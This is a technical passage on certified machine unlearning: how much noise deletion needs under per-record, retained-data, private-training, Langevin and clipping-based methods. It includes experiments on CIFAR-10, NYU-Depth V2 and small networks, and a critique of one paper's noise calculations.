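If training goes through batches in a fixed order, the code updates only the records in the current batch. It stores g for each record, along with the step at which g last changed. When the record's batch comes up again, the code multiplies g by c once for every step in between. The deletion phase can run through the same batches without the record, so K steps may be less than one pass over the data. The contraction factor must hold for every batch.

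For a request to delete several records at once, s_k becomes η times the length of the sum of their gradients. An operator who knows in advance which records belong together, such as all the scans of one patient, can keep one extra number for each group. If the groups don't overlap, training still takes the same order of computation. For a group that nobody anticipated, the sum of the individual g values is still a valid bound, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths.

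Keeping one total for a group of records can require much less noise than adding up their separate g values. Suppose a patient has five scans, each like the record in the example. Adding up the five g values gives 0.317 and a step noise of 0.35. If the five gradients were perpendicular at every step, the group total would be 0.142 and the noise 0.16. If they all pointed the same way, the group total would still be 0.317 and the noise 0.35.

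### How much records differ

Benarroch and colleagues tested the theorem on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained only a linear classifier, using features that a pretrained network extracted from each image, with T = 1,000, K = 100 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Before any deletion, the classifier labeled 98.1% of the test images correctly. They calculated the noise needed to delete each of the 20,000 training images and compared it with a uniform level high enough to cover the worst training image at every step.

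For the median image, the uniform noise level was 161 times higher than necessary. This is because the gradient of the loss on an image almost vanishes once the classifier fits that image, so the image adds almost nothing more to g. Images that the model still misclassifies keep gradients near the maximum throughout training, and all 173 of them required more than 45% of the uniform noise.

| Target ε | Test accuracy with uniform noise | Average test accuracy with noise set per record | Requests that cost at most one percentage point |
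|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.8% | 95.2% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 82.0% | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 97.4% | 98.1% | 100% |

The averages don't show how low accuracy falls for difficult requests. At ε = 0.1, it is below 57.4% for one request in a hundred. At ε = 10, which is a weak guarantee, the choice of method makes little difference.

A loose bound could exaggerate the differences between records, so Benarroch and colleagues also retrained the classifier without each of eight images and measured how far the parameters moved. The true distances varied by a factor of 2,000. The bound g was 1.3 to 2.6 times the true distance, and it was loosest for the images that need little noise. The sample was small, but it ranged from the least to the most influential image.

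### Adding the noise once, at the end

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) proposed an earlier method that runs the K steps on the retained set without noise and perturbs the parameters once, just before publication. With the gap from the worked example, this single draw would need a standard deviation of 0.0573/0.268 ≈ 0.214. Ten noisy steps build up the same amount of noise in the flattest direction, but the single draw adds that amount in every direction. For a quadratic error, spreading the noise over the steps is therefore never worse and usually better.

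Instead of tracking individual records, Neel and colleagues assume that every example's loss has a gradient of length at most L and curvature between m and M. Adding or removing one of n records then moves the minimum of the average loss by at most 2L/(mn). With a step size of 2/(M + m), the contraction factor is γ = (M − m)/(M + m). After K steps, the updated model and a retrained one are both close to the new minimum and therefore to each other. The noise has to hide the distance between them, which shrinks roughly as γ^K.

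With the constants of the worked example, their formula gives a noise of about 37 after ten steps, about 170 times the 0.214 above. Much of the excess comes from a broader guarantee than an operator with a single deletion request needs. The formula covers an endless series of additions and deletions, each starting from where the last one stopped, which accounts for a factor of about 10. Another factor of about 13 arises because they bound the distance between fully trained models, measure it by way of the minimum, and allow the dataset to shrink to half its size. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from a loose conversion to ε and δ.

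When the loss is convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add a penalty on large parameters and choose its size to balance the error it causes against the reduction in noise. The running-total method works without a penalty. With c = 1, the gap in the example grows to 0.1 and the step noise to 0.118.

In the basic version of Descent-to-Delete, the operator keeps the parameters from before noise is added secret and starts the next update from them. Anyone who obtained them would have a model that the certificate does not cover. Neel and colleagues call a method perfect if it saves only the published, noisy parameters. Their theorem allows this for strongly convex losses, but each update must first recover from the previous noise. With γ = 0.99, 1,000 parameters and the same ε and δ, the theorem requires more than 1,300 steps for the first request.

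### Noise set by the retained data

The constants m and M in Descent-to-Delete must hold for every possible dataset. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, show that a deletion certificate needs only constants that hold for the retained data. They define the retain sensitivity of a retained set R as the furthest the output could move, before noise is added, if training had also included any m further records, where m is now the number of records to delete. They set the noise by the older textbook rule, using retain sensitivity as the sensitivity, and prove that the pipeline comparison then holds for every retained set and every request to delete m records.

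The deletion run can work out R from the full dataset and the request, and the reference run receives R directly, so both can compute the same noise level. Their outputs are two Gaussians of equal spread whose means differ by at most the retain sensitivity. Setting the noise's standard deviation to the retain sensitivity divided by the target μ, instead of using the textbook rule, would give the same ε and δ with less noise.

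Differential privacy does not allow this shortcut, because the two datasets it compares can need different amounts of noise. Suppose a statistician publishes the median income of eight people, five with no income and three with 100,000. The median is 0, and adding or removing any one person leaves it at 0, so the noise fitted to this dataset is zero. If a ninth person with an income of 100,000 joins, the median is still 0, but adding one more such person would raise it to 50,000, so the fitted noise is large. Anyone who sees a published value other than 0 then knows that the ninth person was in the data.

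If the ninth person instead asks for deletion, both runs set their noise using the same eight people's data. Both add no noise and publish 0, so the result reveals nothing about the ninth person. It does reveal something about the other eight, but a deletion certificate does not protect them.

For models trained to the exact minimum, the gain comes from curvature. In general, one record can move the minimum by at most L/(nλ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Heinzler and colleagues replace λ with λ_R, which adds the curvature supplied by the retained data. For squared error, this extra curvature is the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. They measured it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits compressed by a random projection. With 15 features it was 0.0251, so at λ = 0.0001 the bound falls by a factor of about 250. With 50 features it was 0.0002, and the bound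 falls by a factor of only 3. In Descent-to-Delete the extra curvature also speeds up convergence, and for a single Newton step the noise bound shrinks with the cube of λ/λ_R.

They then trained logistic regressions to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and deleted one record with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. When the penalty was small, noise based on worst-case constants often left the classifier close to random guessing, while noise based on the retained data could bring its accuracy close to that of retraining. The improvement depends heavily on the compression. Without compression, the smallest eigenvalue is near zero, and for squared error with 50 features and a small penalty, even 1,000 steps of Descent-to-Delete did not restore the accuracy. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute the retain sensitivity efficiently in general, and their experiments use upper bounds on it.

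The two approaches can probably be combined. The proof for the running totals uses contraction only for steps on the retained data, so c could include curvature from those data as well as from the penalty. An operator who learns that curvature only after training would have to store each record's full list of gradient lengths, because g is computed with a fixed value of c.

### What the noise level reveals

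Noise based on the retained set must still be large enough to cover the most influential records that could have been added to it. Noise based on the deleted record can be much lower, but Heinzler and colleagues reject it for their definition because the reference run is trained without that record and so could not compute the same noise level. Benarroch and colleagues instead give the reference run the same noise level, so their certificate does not cover what the noise level reveals.

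The noise level reveals how strongly the deleted record influenced training. For the image classifier, a high level suggests that the model misclassified the deleted image. In a medical dataset, it might suggest an unusual patient. Even if the certificate omits the noise level, someone who knows the retained data can estimate it by training a model on them without noise and measuring its distance from the released model. With the image classifier's 7,690 parameters, this estimate should be accurate to within about 1%.

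Randomising the noise level does not solve the problem either. The operator may raise the noise above what a record requires but never lower it, so the most influential record always gets the maximum. For the level to reveal little, every other record must get the maximum almost as often. Benarroch and colleagues prove that making the level (ε′, δ′)-indistinguishable between any two records requires each request to get at least the maximum noise with probability no less than e^(−ε′)(1 − δ′). For ε′ = 0.1 and a tiny δ′, this probability is about 90%, which removes nearly all the benefit of setting the noise per record.

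To limit the leak, they have the operator publish a short list of noise levels before seeing any data. Each level is twice the one below, and the top level is high enough for any request. Each deletion then uses the lowest sufficient level. The certificate remains valid because more noise never weakens the guarantee, and because the levels double, the operator adds at most twice the necessary noise. An observer learns only which level the operator used. In the depth regression, five representative records needed noise levels that differed by a factor of about ten. Five levels cover that range, and the choice among them reveals at most 2.3 bits. Covering all 38,400 training records takes seven levels, or less than 3 bits. The noise levels needed for the image classifier's records differ by a factor of about a thousand, which by the same calculation takes 11 or 12 levels and about 3.5 bits.

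If two records share a level, deleting either one produces a model close to the same reference model. The two resulting models are therefore (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-indistinguishable, which limits how well an observer who knows the retained data can tell which record the operator deleted. In the worked example, these parameters are 2 and about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.

The limit in bits is an average over requests, and a deletion at a rare noise level reveals more than the average. Only about 1% of the classifier's training images need more than half the uniform noise. If the uniform level is the top of the list, a deletion at that level shows that the record is among the 220 or so most influential of 20,000, which reveals more than 6 bits about it. The people behind such records may have the most reason to object. Where being an outlier is sensitive, the operator should use one level for every request, or set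 the noise from the retained data, and accept the loss of accuracy.

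## Setting the deletion noise after noisy training

If an operator adds enough noise during training to make it μ-GDP for the removal of one record, the trained model is already hard to distinguish from one trained without that record. When someone requests deletion, the operator erases the stored copy of the record and leaves the model unchanged. This takes no further computation, and the guarantee also covers copies of the original model that other people already hold. However, the training noise reduces the model's accuracy.

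### What private training costs for several records

The guarantee weakens as more records are deleted. Dong and colleagues proved that μ-GDP for one record implies kμ-GDP for any k records, and that no smaller value holds in general. The proof changes one record at a time. If a test flags the model from one dataset with probability α, it flags the model from a neighbouring dataset with probability at most

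1 − G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ).

Each record adds another μ, so after k records the limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + kμ). Composition over k separate releases gives only √k·μ because each release has its own noise. Here the k records share the same noise and may all shift the model in the same direction.

A model with μ = 0.268 per record has ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For ten records, μ is 2.68 and ε is about 14.4, which is barely a guarantee. To keep μ at 0.268 for ten records, the operator needs ten times as much noise in every training step. The operator must choose the number of records before training, and must include everyone who might ask for deletion while the model is in use.

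Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, worked out how many deletions this approach allows. For convex losses with bounded gradients, a privately trained model with d parameters and n records can cover about

n·ε·a / √(d·log(1/δ))

deletions while its expected error on new data stays within a of the best achievable. With a million records, 10,000 parameters, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁷ and a = 0.01, this is about 25 deletions, ignoring constants. For strongly convex losses √a replaces a, and the number rises to about 250.

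They also proved that, for some losses, no deletion procedure that sees only the trained model and the records to delete can improve on these limits, even if it changes the model. An operator who wants more deletions at the same accuracy therefore has to store other information, such as the retained set. Huang and Canonne describe the deletions that private training covers as a bonus for an operator who needs differential privacy anyway, and do not present private training as the best way to delete.

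### Langevin unlearning

A compromise is to train with less noise than a full advance certificate needs and make up the difference after a deletion request. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same noisy gradient step for training and deletion. The operator trains on the full dataset, replaces the deleted record with any other record, and runs K more steps with the same noise. Whenever a step takes the parameters outside a ball of fixed radius, the operator moves them back to the nearest point in the ball. The name comes from Langevin dynamics, a physical model of a particle that moves under a force and random knocks.

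The reference is a retrained model, which works because training is noisy. The analysis assumes that every example's loss is smooth and has a gradient of length at most L, or that the operator clips gradients to that length. It also assumes training has run until the distribution of the parameters stops changing. Chien and colleagues prove that this limiting distribution exists and is unique for each dataset. Deletion then moves the parameters' distribution from the limiting distribution of the old dataset towards that of the new one.

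They measure the distance between the two with a Rényi bound. Suppose the average loss has curvature at least m in every direction. At order ρ, the bound after training is

D₀ = 8ρηL² / (m·n²·ν²),

and K deletion steps reduce it to about

D_K = D₀ · exp(−2Kηm/ρ).

Deleting k records together multiplies D₀ by k². Deletion can take much less computation than retraining because of the factor 1/n². With a large dataset, the trained model starts very close to its target, while a model retrained from scratch may start far from it.

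The ρ in the exponent is a serious weakness because it makes the bound shrink more slowly at higher orders. If ηm = 0.01, halving the bound takes about 35 steps at an order just above 1 but about 350 at order 10. Certificates with a small ε depend on high orders. Accounting in μ avoids this problem because contraction shrinks the gap between the two runs equally fast at every false alarm rate.

Chien and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression with two image datasets. Deleting one record with a single step gave accuracy close to that of retraining for every ε from 0.1 to 5. By the formula above, one step changes the bound very little when the penalty is small, so nearly all of this guarantee must come from the training noise. The deletion steps matter more for large groups. In one test with 100 records, the trained model had ε ≈ 100, and reducing this to 1 took up to about 2,500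 further steps across the noise levels they tried, compared with 10,000 for retraining. The comparison may overstate the advantage of deletion, because training started from parameters drawn around 1,000, far from the optimum.

The theory also gives a bound for non-convex losses, but Chien and colleagues say it is too loose to use. The bound depends on a constant that limits how slowly the starting point's influence fades over the noisy steps, and their estimate of this constant grows like exp(4R²/ν²), where R is the radius of the ball. With R = 1 and ν = 0.1, that is e⁴⁰⁰, and halving the bound would take more than 10¹⁷⁰ steps.

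### Deleting with mini-batches

The same group extended the method to mini-batches in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The operator randomly splits the data once into n/b batches of size b and goes through them in the same order during training and deletion. Through training, the analysis now follows the largest distance between the two runs when they share their noise, rather than the Rényi bound. This distance is much like the running total g for noiseless training.

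The deleted record acts once per pass and moves the parameters by at most 2ηL/b. Each of the n/b steps in a pass shrinks earlier differences by the factor c. At the end of a long training run, the distance is therefore at most

Z = (2ηL/b) / (1 − c^(n/b)),

and K further passes reduce it to Z·c^(Kn/b). Take 10,000 records, L = 1, η = 0.1 and c = 0.999. With batches of 100, Z is about 0.021, and one pass shrinks it by 9.5%. With the full dataset in every step, Z is 0.020, but one pass is a single step and shrinks it by only 0.1%.

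Very small batches make ordinary training less accurate. When Chien and colleagues reduced the batch size from 32 to 1, accuracy fell from 87% to 64% on handwritten digits and from 97% to 81% on photographs. Drawing new batches at every step makes the bound worse, because the proof must then account for the record at every step.

Their Rényi bound after deletion is ρ(Z·c^(Kn/b)/ν)², which reflects only about one draw of noise however many deletion steps the operator runs, whereas the auxiliary path analysis includes every draw. With c = 0.99 and ten steps, the ten draws together have about three times the standard deviation of one, so accounting in μ certifies the same guarantee with less than a third of the noise.

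The method requires convexity. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, c is 1 and Z grows in proportion to the number of training passes, up to the diameter of the ball. Once Z reaches the diameter, the bound gives deletion no advantage over retraining.

### Why noisy training makes noise per record harder

Both versions of Langevin unlearning use a single gradient bound for all records. After noiseless training, the deletion noise is set from the gradient lengths logged for each record. These lengths cannot replace the single bound after noisy training, because the proof needs bounds s_k that are fixed before the noise is drawn.

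The operator needs a separate bound for each record and each step, computed from the data alone, that the random gradient will almost never exceed. Benarroch and colleagues found such bounds for ridge regression but have none for other models trained with noise.

### Computing the bounds for ridge regression

Let x be the input vector of the record to be deleted and y its target value. The record's gradient at step k is x times the prediction error r_k = x·θ(k) − y, so its sensitivity at that step is η‖x‖·|r_k|, where only r_k is random.

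In ridge regression the gradient is a linear function of the parameters, and a training step has the form

θ(k+1) = Wθ(k) + ηXᵀY + νξ_k, with W = I − η(XᵀX + λI),

where X holds all the inputs and Y all the targets. Each step multiplies the parameters by a fixed matrix, adds a fixed vector and adds Gaussian noise. If training starts from a fixed point, θ(k) is therefore exactly Gaussian at every step, and so is r_k. Its mean and variance are

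u_k = x·(Wᵏθ(0) + η Σ WʲXᵀY) − y and v_k = ν² Σ ‖Wʲx‖²,

with both sums running over j from 0 to k − 1. The mean is the error that the record would have at that step without noise. The variance adds up what remains of each earlier draw.

The ratio r_k²/v_k then has a non-central chi-squared distribution, the distribution of the square of a normal variable whose mean is not zero. It has one degree of freedom for each output of the model, and software can compute its quantiles. The operator sets aside a small probability δ_s that some bound fails and spreads it over the T training steps. The bound is

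s_k = η‖x‖·√(v_k·q_k),

where q_k is the value that r_k²/v_k exceeds with probability δ_s/T. The chance that any of the bounds fails during training is then at most δ_s.

Allowing for so many steps loosens each bound only slightly, because normal tails fall off quickly. With T = 800 and δ_s = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, each bound may fail with probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to about 5.5 standard deviations. If a record has a mean error of 0.5 and the noise moves its prediction by a standard deviation of 0.02, the bound on the error is about 0.61.

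The conversion from ε to the target μ uses the rest of the total δ, called δ_m. Benarroch and colleagues split δ evenly, but a split of one to ten in either direction changes the relevant factors by only a few per cent.

With fixed bounds available, the formula μ = N/√V applies, and the operator solves it for the deletion noise:

ν_del² = (N²/μ² − V_train) / Σ c^(2k),

where V_train is the part of V that comes from training and k runs over the K deletion steps. Training noise appears on both sides of this calculation. It increases V_train, which lowers the deletion noise, but it also increases v_k and therefore N. If the training noise is too large for the usual condition on V and N, the operator has to solve the quadratic program instead.

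The operator stores nothing for individual records during training. The same decomposition of XᵀX can be used for all requests, and Benarroch and colleagues computed the noise levels for all 38,400 records of their dataset in 6.6 seconds. The method also works for a group of records that nobody anticipated, because the distribution of the group's summed gradient can be computed from the data in the same way.

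### Why one cannot simply assume that the bounds hold

The bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ_s. Selecting only the runs in which they hold changes the distribution of the noise, so it is not valid to apply the theorem to those runs and add δ_s at the end.

Suppose a record shifts an output from 0 to 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and we keep only those runs with the record in which the noise lies between −5 and 5. The output of these runs can never exceed 5.1, but the output without the record can, so an output of 5.2 would prove that the record was not used. The selected noise is no longer Gaussian, so the formula for μ does not apply to it. The problem is worse in training because selecting runs by their gradient length at step 500, which depends on all earlier noise draws, also makes those draws depend on each other.

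Benarroch and colleagues avoid this with a virtual training procedure that exists only in the proof. It is the same as the real one, except that it clips the deleted record's contribution to s_k at every step. The argument then has three parts:

1. In the virtual procedure the bounds always hold and the noise is still independent and Gaussian, so the μ bound applies. It gives an (ε, δ_m) guarantee.
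2. If the real and virtual procedures use the same noise, they produce the same model unless a bound fails. The probability of any outcome therefore differs between them by at most δ_s.
3. The reference run does not contain the record, so there is nothing to clip, and it is the same in both cases.

For every set E of models, this gives

P[real ∈ E] ≤ P[virtual ∈ E] + δ_s ≤ e^ε · P[reference ∈ E] + δ_m + δ_s.

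Clipping one record could stop the training steps from contracting, but the proof still holds because it uses contraction only for the steps without that record.

The inequality covers one direction. The same argument in the other direction gives a δ of δ_m + e^ε·δ_s, because e^ε now multiplies the failure probability. With ε = 1 and δ split evenly between δ_m and δ_s, a certificate that covers both directions needs a δ about 1.9 times as large as a certificate that covers only the first. The real procedure does not satisfy μ-GDP exactly. For any false alarm rate, the detection rate can exceed the Gaussian limit by up to δ_s, so a certificate that reports μ should also report δ_s.

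### Estimating depth from photographs

Benarroch and colleagues tested the theorem on NYU-Depth V2, a set of indoor photographs with measured distances. They used 150 photographs for training, 25 for choosing the penalty and 25 for testing. DINOv2, a pretrained image network that they left unchanged, divided each photograph into 256 patches and represented each patch as 1,536 numbers. A ridge regression with 1,537 parameters, including a constant, estimated the typical depth of each patch in metres. The training set had 38,400 patches, and each deletion request concerned one patch. They trained for T = 800 steps, deleted with K = 80, and set δ to 1/38,400.

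The theorem gives a deletion noise level for each training patch. A uniform level, computed from the largest bound of any patch at each step, was higher by a median factor of 11. It was at least twice as high as necessary for 98.9% of the patches (all but 433) and at least ten times as high for 55.8%.

The table shows the noise and the resulting test error (root mean square), with the noise converted to ν.

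| ε | Uniform noise | Median noise per record | Test error, uniform | Median test error, per record | 90% of requests stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.0105 | 24.1 m | 2.3 m | 4.9 m |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.0024 | 5.6 m | 0.75 m | 1.25 m |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.0013 | 3.0 m | 0.61 m | 0.81 m |

All the true depths are less than 10 metres, so a model with an error of 24 metres is useless. At ε = 1, most deletions leave a working model.

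For the median patch at ε = 1, I calculate that the training noise, with ν ≈ 0.00007, supplies only about 1.4% of V. Before deletion, the same formula gives that patch a μ of at least 2.3, so training alone barely protects it. Noiseless training also needs no δ_s, so it seems the better choice if an operator has no other reason to add noise during training.

More deletion steps always reduced the error, but by less and less. Longer training increased the noise needed for deletion, because the sensitivities keep adding up. Benarroch and colleagues recommend against training far beyond the point where the model stops improving, but they do not recommend stopping early to limit this noise. They also ran a version with batches in a fixed order. With batches of 256, the 80 deletion steps covered only about half the dataset, and the differences between patches remained.

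### Comparison with the other methods

The comparison with other methods follows five patches, chosen to range from low to high average gradient length. The two private baselines clip every gradient at 42, close to the 85th percentile of the average lengths.

| Method | Test error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Noise per record, five selected patches | 0.8, 1.7, 2.2, 3.0 and 5.8 m |
| The same accounting with the clipping bound for everyone | 4.5 m |
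| Langevin unlearning | 5.4 m |
| Private training, no deletion steps | 3.7–3.9 m |

Per-record noise is clearly the best method for four of the five patches and the worst for the fifth. The baselines use clipping to limit the effect of an influential patch, while the per-record method has to hide the full effect. From the figures for the whole training set, I estimate that per-record noise would do better than private training at ε = 0.1 for between 70% and 90% of deletion requests, and worse for the rest.

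The advantage shrinks as ε grows. Benarroch and colleagues report substantially lower errors than private training for most of the selected patches up to ε = 0.5. From about ε = 0.5, Langevin unlearning and their accounting with the clipping bound agree within the error bars. At ε = 1, the five patches have errors between 0.55 and 0.89 metres.

Langevin unlearning does worse than private training at ε = 0.1 despite running 80 extra steps, mostly because of its accounting. At this ε and δ, the Rényi conversion requires μ ≈ 0.022, while the exact conversion allows 0.035, so the Rényi conversion requires about 60% more noise. At the best Rényi order, around 200, the 80 extra steps lower the bound by less than 0.1%. With the same noise, those steps would lower μ by about 9%.

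Private training also outperforms deletion with per-record accounting when that accounting uses the clipping bound for every record. Private training spreads its noise over 800 steps, while deletion has to add nearly all of its noise in 80 larger draws, which harm the model more in directions where the training error curves steeply.

The Newton certificate is meaningless for runs this short, because it depends on the gradient left after the Newton step. That gradient fell from 452 after 1,000 training steps to 1.07 after 5,000, which gives an ε of about 10. From 10,000 steps on it stayed at 0.47, presumably because of single-precision rounding, so ε never fell below about 4 at that noise level. Even these values are optimistic for the Newton step, because Benarroch and colleagues used the measured gradient instead of the much larger bound they could prove.

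### How far these results carry over

Five patches are too few to support a general claim, and they leave out the hardest cases. Benarroch and colleagues chose them from the 93% of patches whose average gradient length is at most 60; the largest average is 254. The calculation for all 38,400 patches is much better evidence. It includes the hardest cases and confirms that the five patches are spread across the rest. It also shows that a few extreme patches determine the uniform noise level.

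The factor of 11 is specific to this dataset and loss. For the image classifier trained without noise, the factor was 161. It is smaller here because most records keep some prediction error under squared error, so their gradients do not vanish, and because the bounds for noisy training add a margin. Records probably differ widely in other models too, but an operator has to compute by how much.

The certificate covers only the linear model. If a deleted photograph was also used to pretrain DINOv2, the features may still depend on it, and adding noise to the linear model, however much, does not remove that dependence.

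A realistic request would also cover a whole photograph, which is 256 patches. If their gradients were perpendicular and each of typical size, the deletion noise would have to be 16 times as high as for one patch, or about 0.020 at ε = 1. That is above the uniform level that already gives an error of 3 metres. The noise would be lower if the gradients partly cancelled and higher if they pointed the same way. Private training does no better, because the group rule turns a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one patch (μ ≈ 0.035) into μ ≈ 9 for the photograph, which is practically no protection.

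## Certifying deletion from a neural network

Most of the bounds so far rely on convexity, because a suitable gradient step on a convex loss never moves two parameter vectors farther apart. A neural network's loss is not convex, so two models that start close together can descend on opposite sides of a ridge, and a record's influence can then grow in later steps instead of fading.

If the gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved, one step multiplies distances by at most 1 + ηM. This factor could replace c in the running total g for noiseless training, but g would soon become too large to be useful. With ηM = 0.01 and a step sensitivity of 0.001, g reaches about 2,100 after 1,000 steps, compared with 1 when c = 1.

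Even this bound requires a value for M. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its slope jumps at zero, so no finite M exists. Networks with smooth functions have a finite M within a bounded region, but it is hard to compute, and an estimate from sampled points may be too low.

### Whether hiding intermediate models still helps

In the earlier example, where the run uses the record only in its first step, 100 steps of noise reduced μ from 1 to 0.1. If each later gradient step instead stretches all distances by 10%, it magnifies the shift along with the earlier noise, and μ levels off at 0.42. If each later step doubles distances, μ levels off at 0.87.

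When steps can stretch distances, the auxiliary path gives no improvement over composition for a record used at every step. Any gap left between the paths grows, so the privacy bound is smallest when the gap is closed immediately, which is equivalent to composition.

*It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which releasing only the final model leaks as much as the composition bound allows when every intermediate model is released. So no theorem that covers all losses can guarantee better privacy from hiding the intermediate models.

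*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) reaches a less absolute conclusion. Hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy when batches are large relative to the noise. When batches are small enough, the measured privacy loss levels off below the composition bound, but it does not fall to zero as it would for a convex loss function. According to the paper, parallel work overlooks this case, which matters in practice. However, the evidence for a gain comes from a particular attack, and a stronger attack might reveal more leakage.

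*Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) shows that the privacy loss approaches a limit exponentially fast if the operator clips gradients and keeps the parameters in a bounded set, even if the training loss is neither convex nor smooth. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) also gives a bound that levels off on a bounded set, but a training loss that is not smooth must still satisfy a weaker condition on how abruptly its gradient changes.

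These results are compatible with the worst-case loss. In a set of diameter D, two runs with gradients clipped to length C are at most D + 2ηC apart just before the last noise draw, so μ cannot exceed (D + 2ηC)/ν. The composition bound eventually passes this limit, and from then on no loss can reach that bound. But the limit can be very high, about 1,000 when D = 10 and ν = 0.01. A certificate for noisy training of a neural network should use composition unless one of the converging bounds gives a smaller number for the actual settings.

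### Clipping in place of convexity

Deletion is easier to certify than training because the deletion steps do not use the record. Certifying it only requires bounding how far apart the two runs start and how far the steps on the retained data can separate them. Koloskova and colleagues bound both by clipping, without assuming anything about the loss or how the operator trained the model.

In their main method, the operator shrinks the trained parameter vector to length at most C₀ and then takes K steps

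θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η(clip(g_k) + λθ(k)) + ν ξ_k,

where g_k is a gradient on retained data, clipped to length C₁, and λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. Two clipped models are at most 2C₀ apart. Two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C₁, even if they point in opposite directions. A step therefore turns a distance z into at most (1 − ηλ)z + 2ηC₁. Non-convexity can now add only a fixed amount per step, whereas before it could multiply the distance.

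Without weight decay, the theorem gives an (ε, δ) guarantee under the pipeline comparison if

ν² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + ηC₁K)² / (ε²K).

With weight decay and ηλ between ½ and 1, the sufficient noise is

ν² = 72ηλ ln(1/δ) · (C₀(1 − ηλ)^K + C₁/λ)² / ε².

Both formulas require ε < 3 ln(1/δ). The proof adapts the shifted Rényi divergence, so shifted interpolation can replace it and give the result in μ. The gap starts at 2C₀ and each step adds 2ηC₁. Without weight decay, the cheapest choice closes the same amount in each step, which never makes the gap negative, and

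μ = 2(C₀ + ηC₁K) / (ν√K).

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this formula needs about 54% of the variance in the theorem. With weight decay, let c = 1 − ηλ. Then

μ = (2C₀c^K + (2C₁/λ)(1 − c^K)) / (ν√((1 − c^(2K))/(1 − c²))).

Taking more steps spreads the noise over more draws but also gives the two runs more time to diverge. Without weight decay, the best number of steps is K = C₀/(ηC₁), which gives ν = 4√(ηC₀C₁)/μ. If C₀ = C₁ = 1 and η = 0.001, the operator takes 1,000 steps and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.47 at each. Adding noise once to the clipped model would require a standard deviation of 7.5. The 1,000 draws add up to a standard deviation of 14.9, about twice as large, so the method helps only if weight decay or the gradient steps undo much of the noise's damage along the way.

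The second method clips the whole model to length C₂ after every gradient step and then adds noise. Let θ_ε(r) be the smallest δ at a given ε for a single Gaussian release with μ = r, by the conversion formula given earlier. Every step multiplies δ by at most θ_ε(2C₂/ν). If the process starts from a model clipped to C₀ with noise ν₀, the guarantee holds once

K ≥ (ln(1/δ) + ln θ_ε(2C₀/ν₀)) / ln(1/θ_ε(2C₂/ν)).

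At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ten noisy steps with no other noise need ν ≈ 1.3C₂, compared with 7.5C₂ for one step.

### Results on small networks

Koloskova and colleagues tested both methods on a network with about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and one with 20,000 for CIFAR-10. They deleted a random 10% of the training data, ran fewer than 100 noisy steps, and then fine-tuned as usual on the retained data. The fine-tuning does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it does not use the deleted records. In the run they plot for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy steps, then overtook that of retraining after about one epoch (one pass over the data) of fine-tuning.

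The table shows how many epochs each method needed on CIFAR-10. The output-noise baseline clips the model, adds noise once and then fine-tunes.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output noise | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The stated guarantee is ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the noise levels in the appendix do not support it. The paper says it computes the noise with a sharper formula than the theorem's. One CIFAR-10 setting has C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, η = 0.01, λ = 50 and K = 11. For this setting, the theorem's formula gives a noise level of ν ≈ 4.3 and the GDP formula gives 1.36, but the appendix lists 0.257. At that level, μ = √2 and ε ≈ 6.6. The other gradient-clipping settings for ε = 1 follow the same pattern, as if the calculation had set μ²/2 equal to ε and left out δ. A valid certificate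 for ε = 1 would need about 5.3 times as much noise.

This also makes the comparison with output noise uneven, because that baseline does use a formula that includes δ, and its μ is only 0.21. The model clipping settings raise a similar doubt. Several use C₂ = ν for six steps, which by the theorem gives δ ≈ 0.018 at ε = 1, unless the tables omit an initial noisy step that supplied the rest.

In a further test that varied the target ε, performance was about the same for runs labelled ε = 1 and ε = 10, and clearly worse for runs labelled ε = 0.1. By the same calculation, the runs labelled 0.1 have μ ≈ 0.45, or ε ≈ 1.8. A true ε of 1 would need still more noise, so the savings in the table probably overstate what an operator could certify.

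The researchers also tested a larger image network, ResNet-18, pretrained on public images. They froze it and trained only a new three-layer head on its output. The frozen network was not trained on the deleted records, so noise in the head is enough to certify the whole model. On CIFAR-10, gradient clipping reached 85% accuracy in 9 epochs, about 10% faster than retraining the head. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining.

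Private training did much worse. It needed about 17 epochs to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and never passed 20% on CIFAR-100 within 50 epochs, even though it only had to meet a nearly meaningless ε = 50 for the deletion of 0.5% of the data. The cause is the group privacy penalty described earlier.

### Noise and the number of parameters

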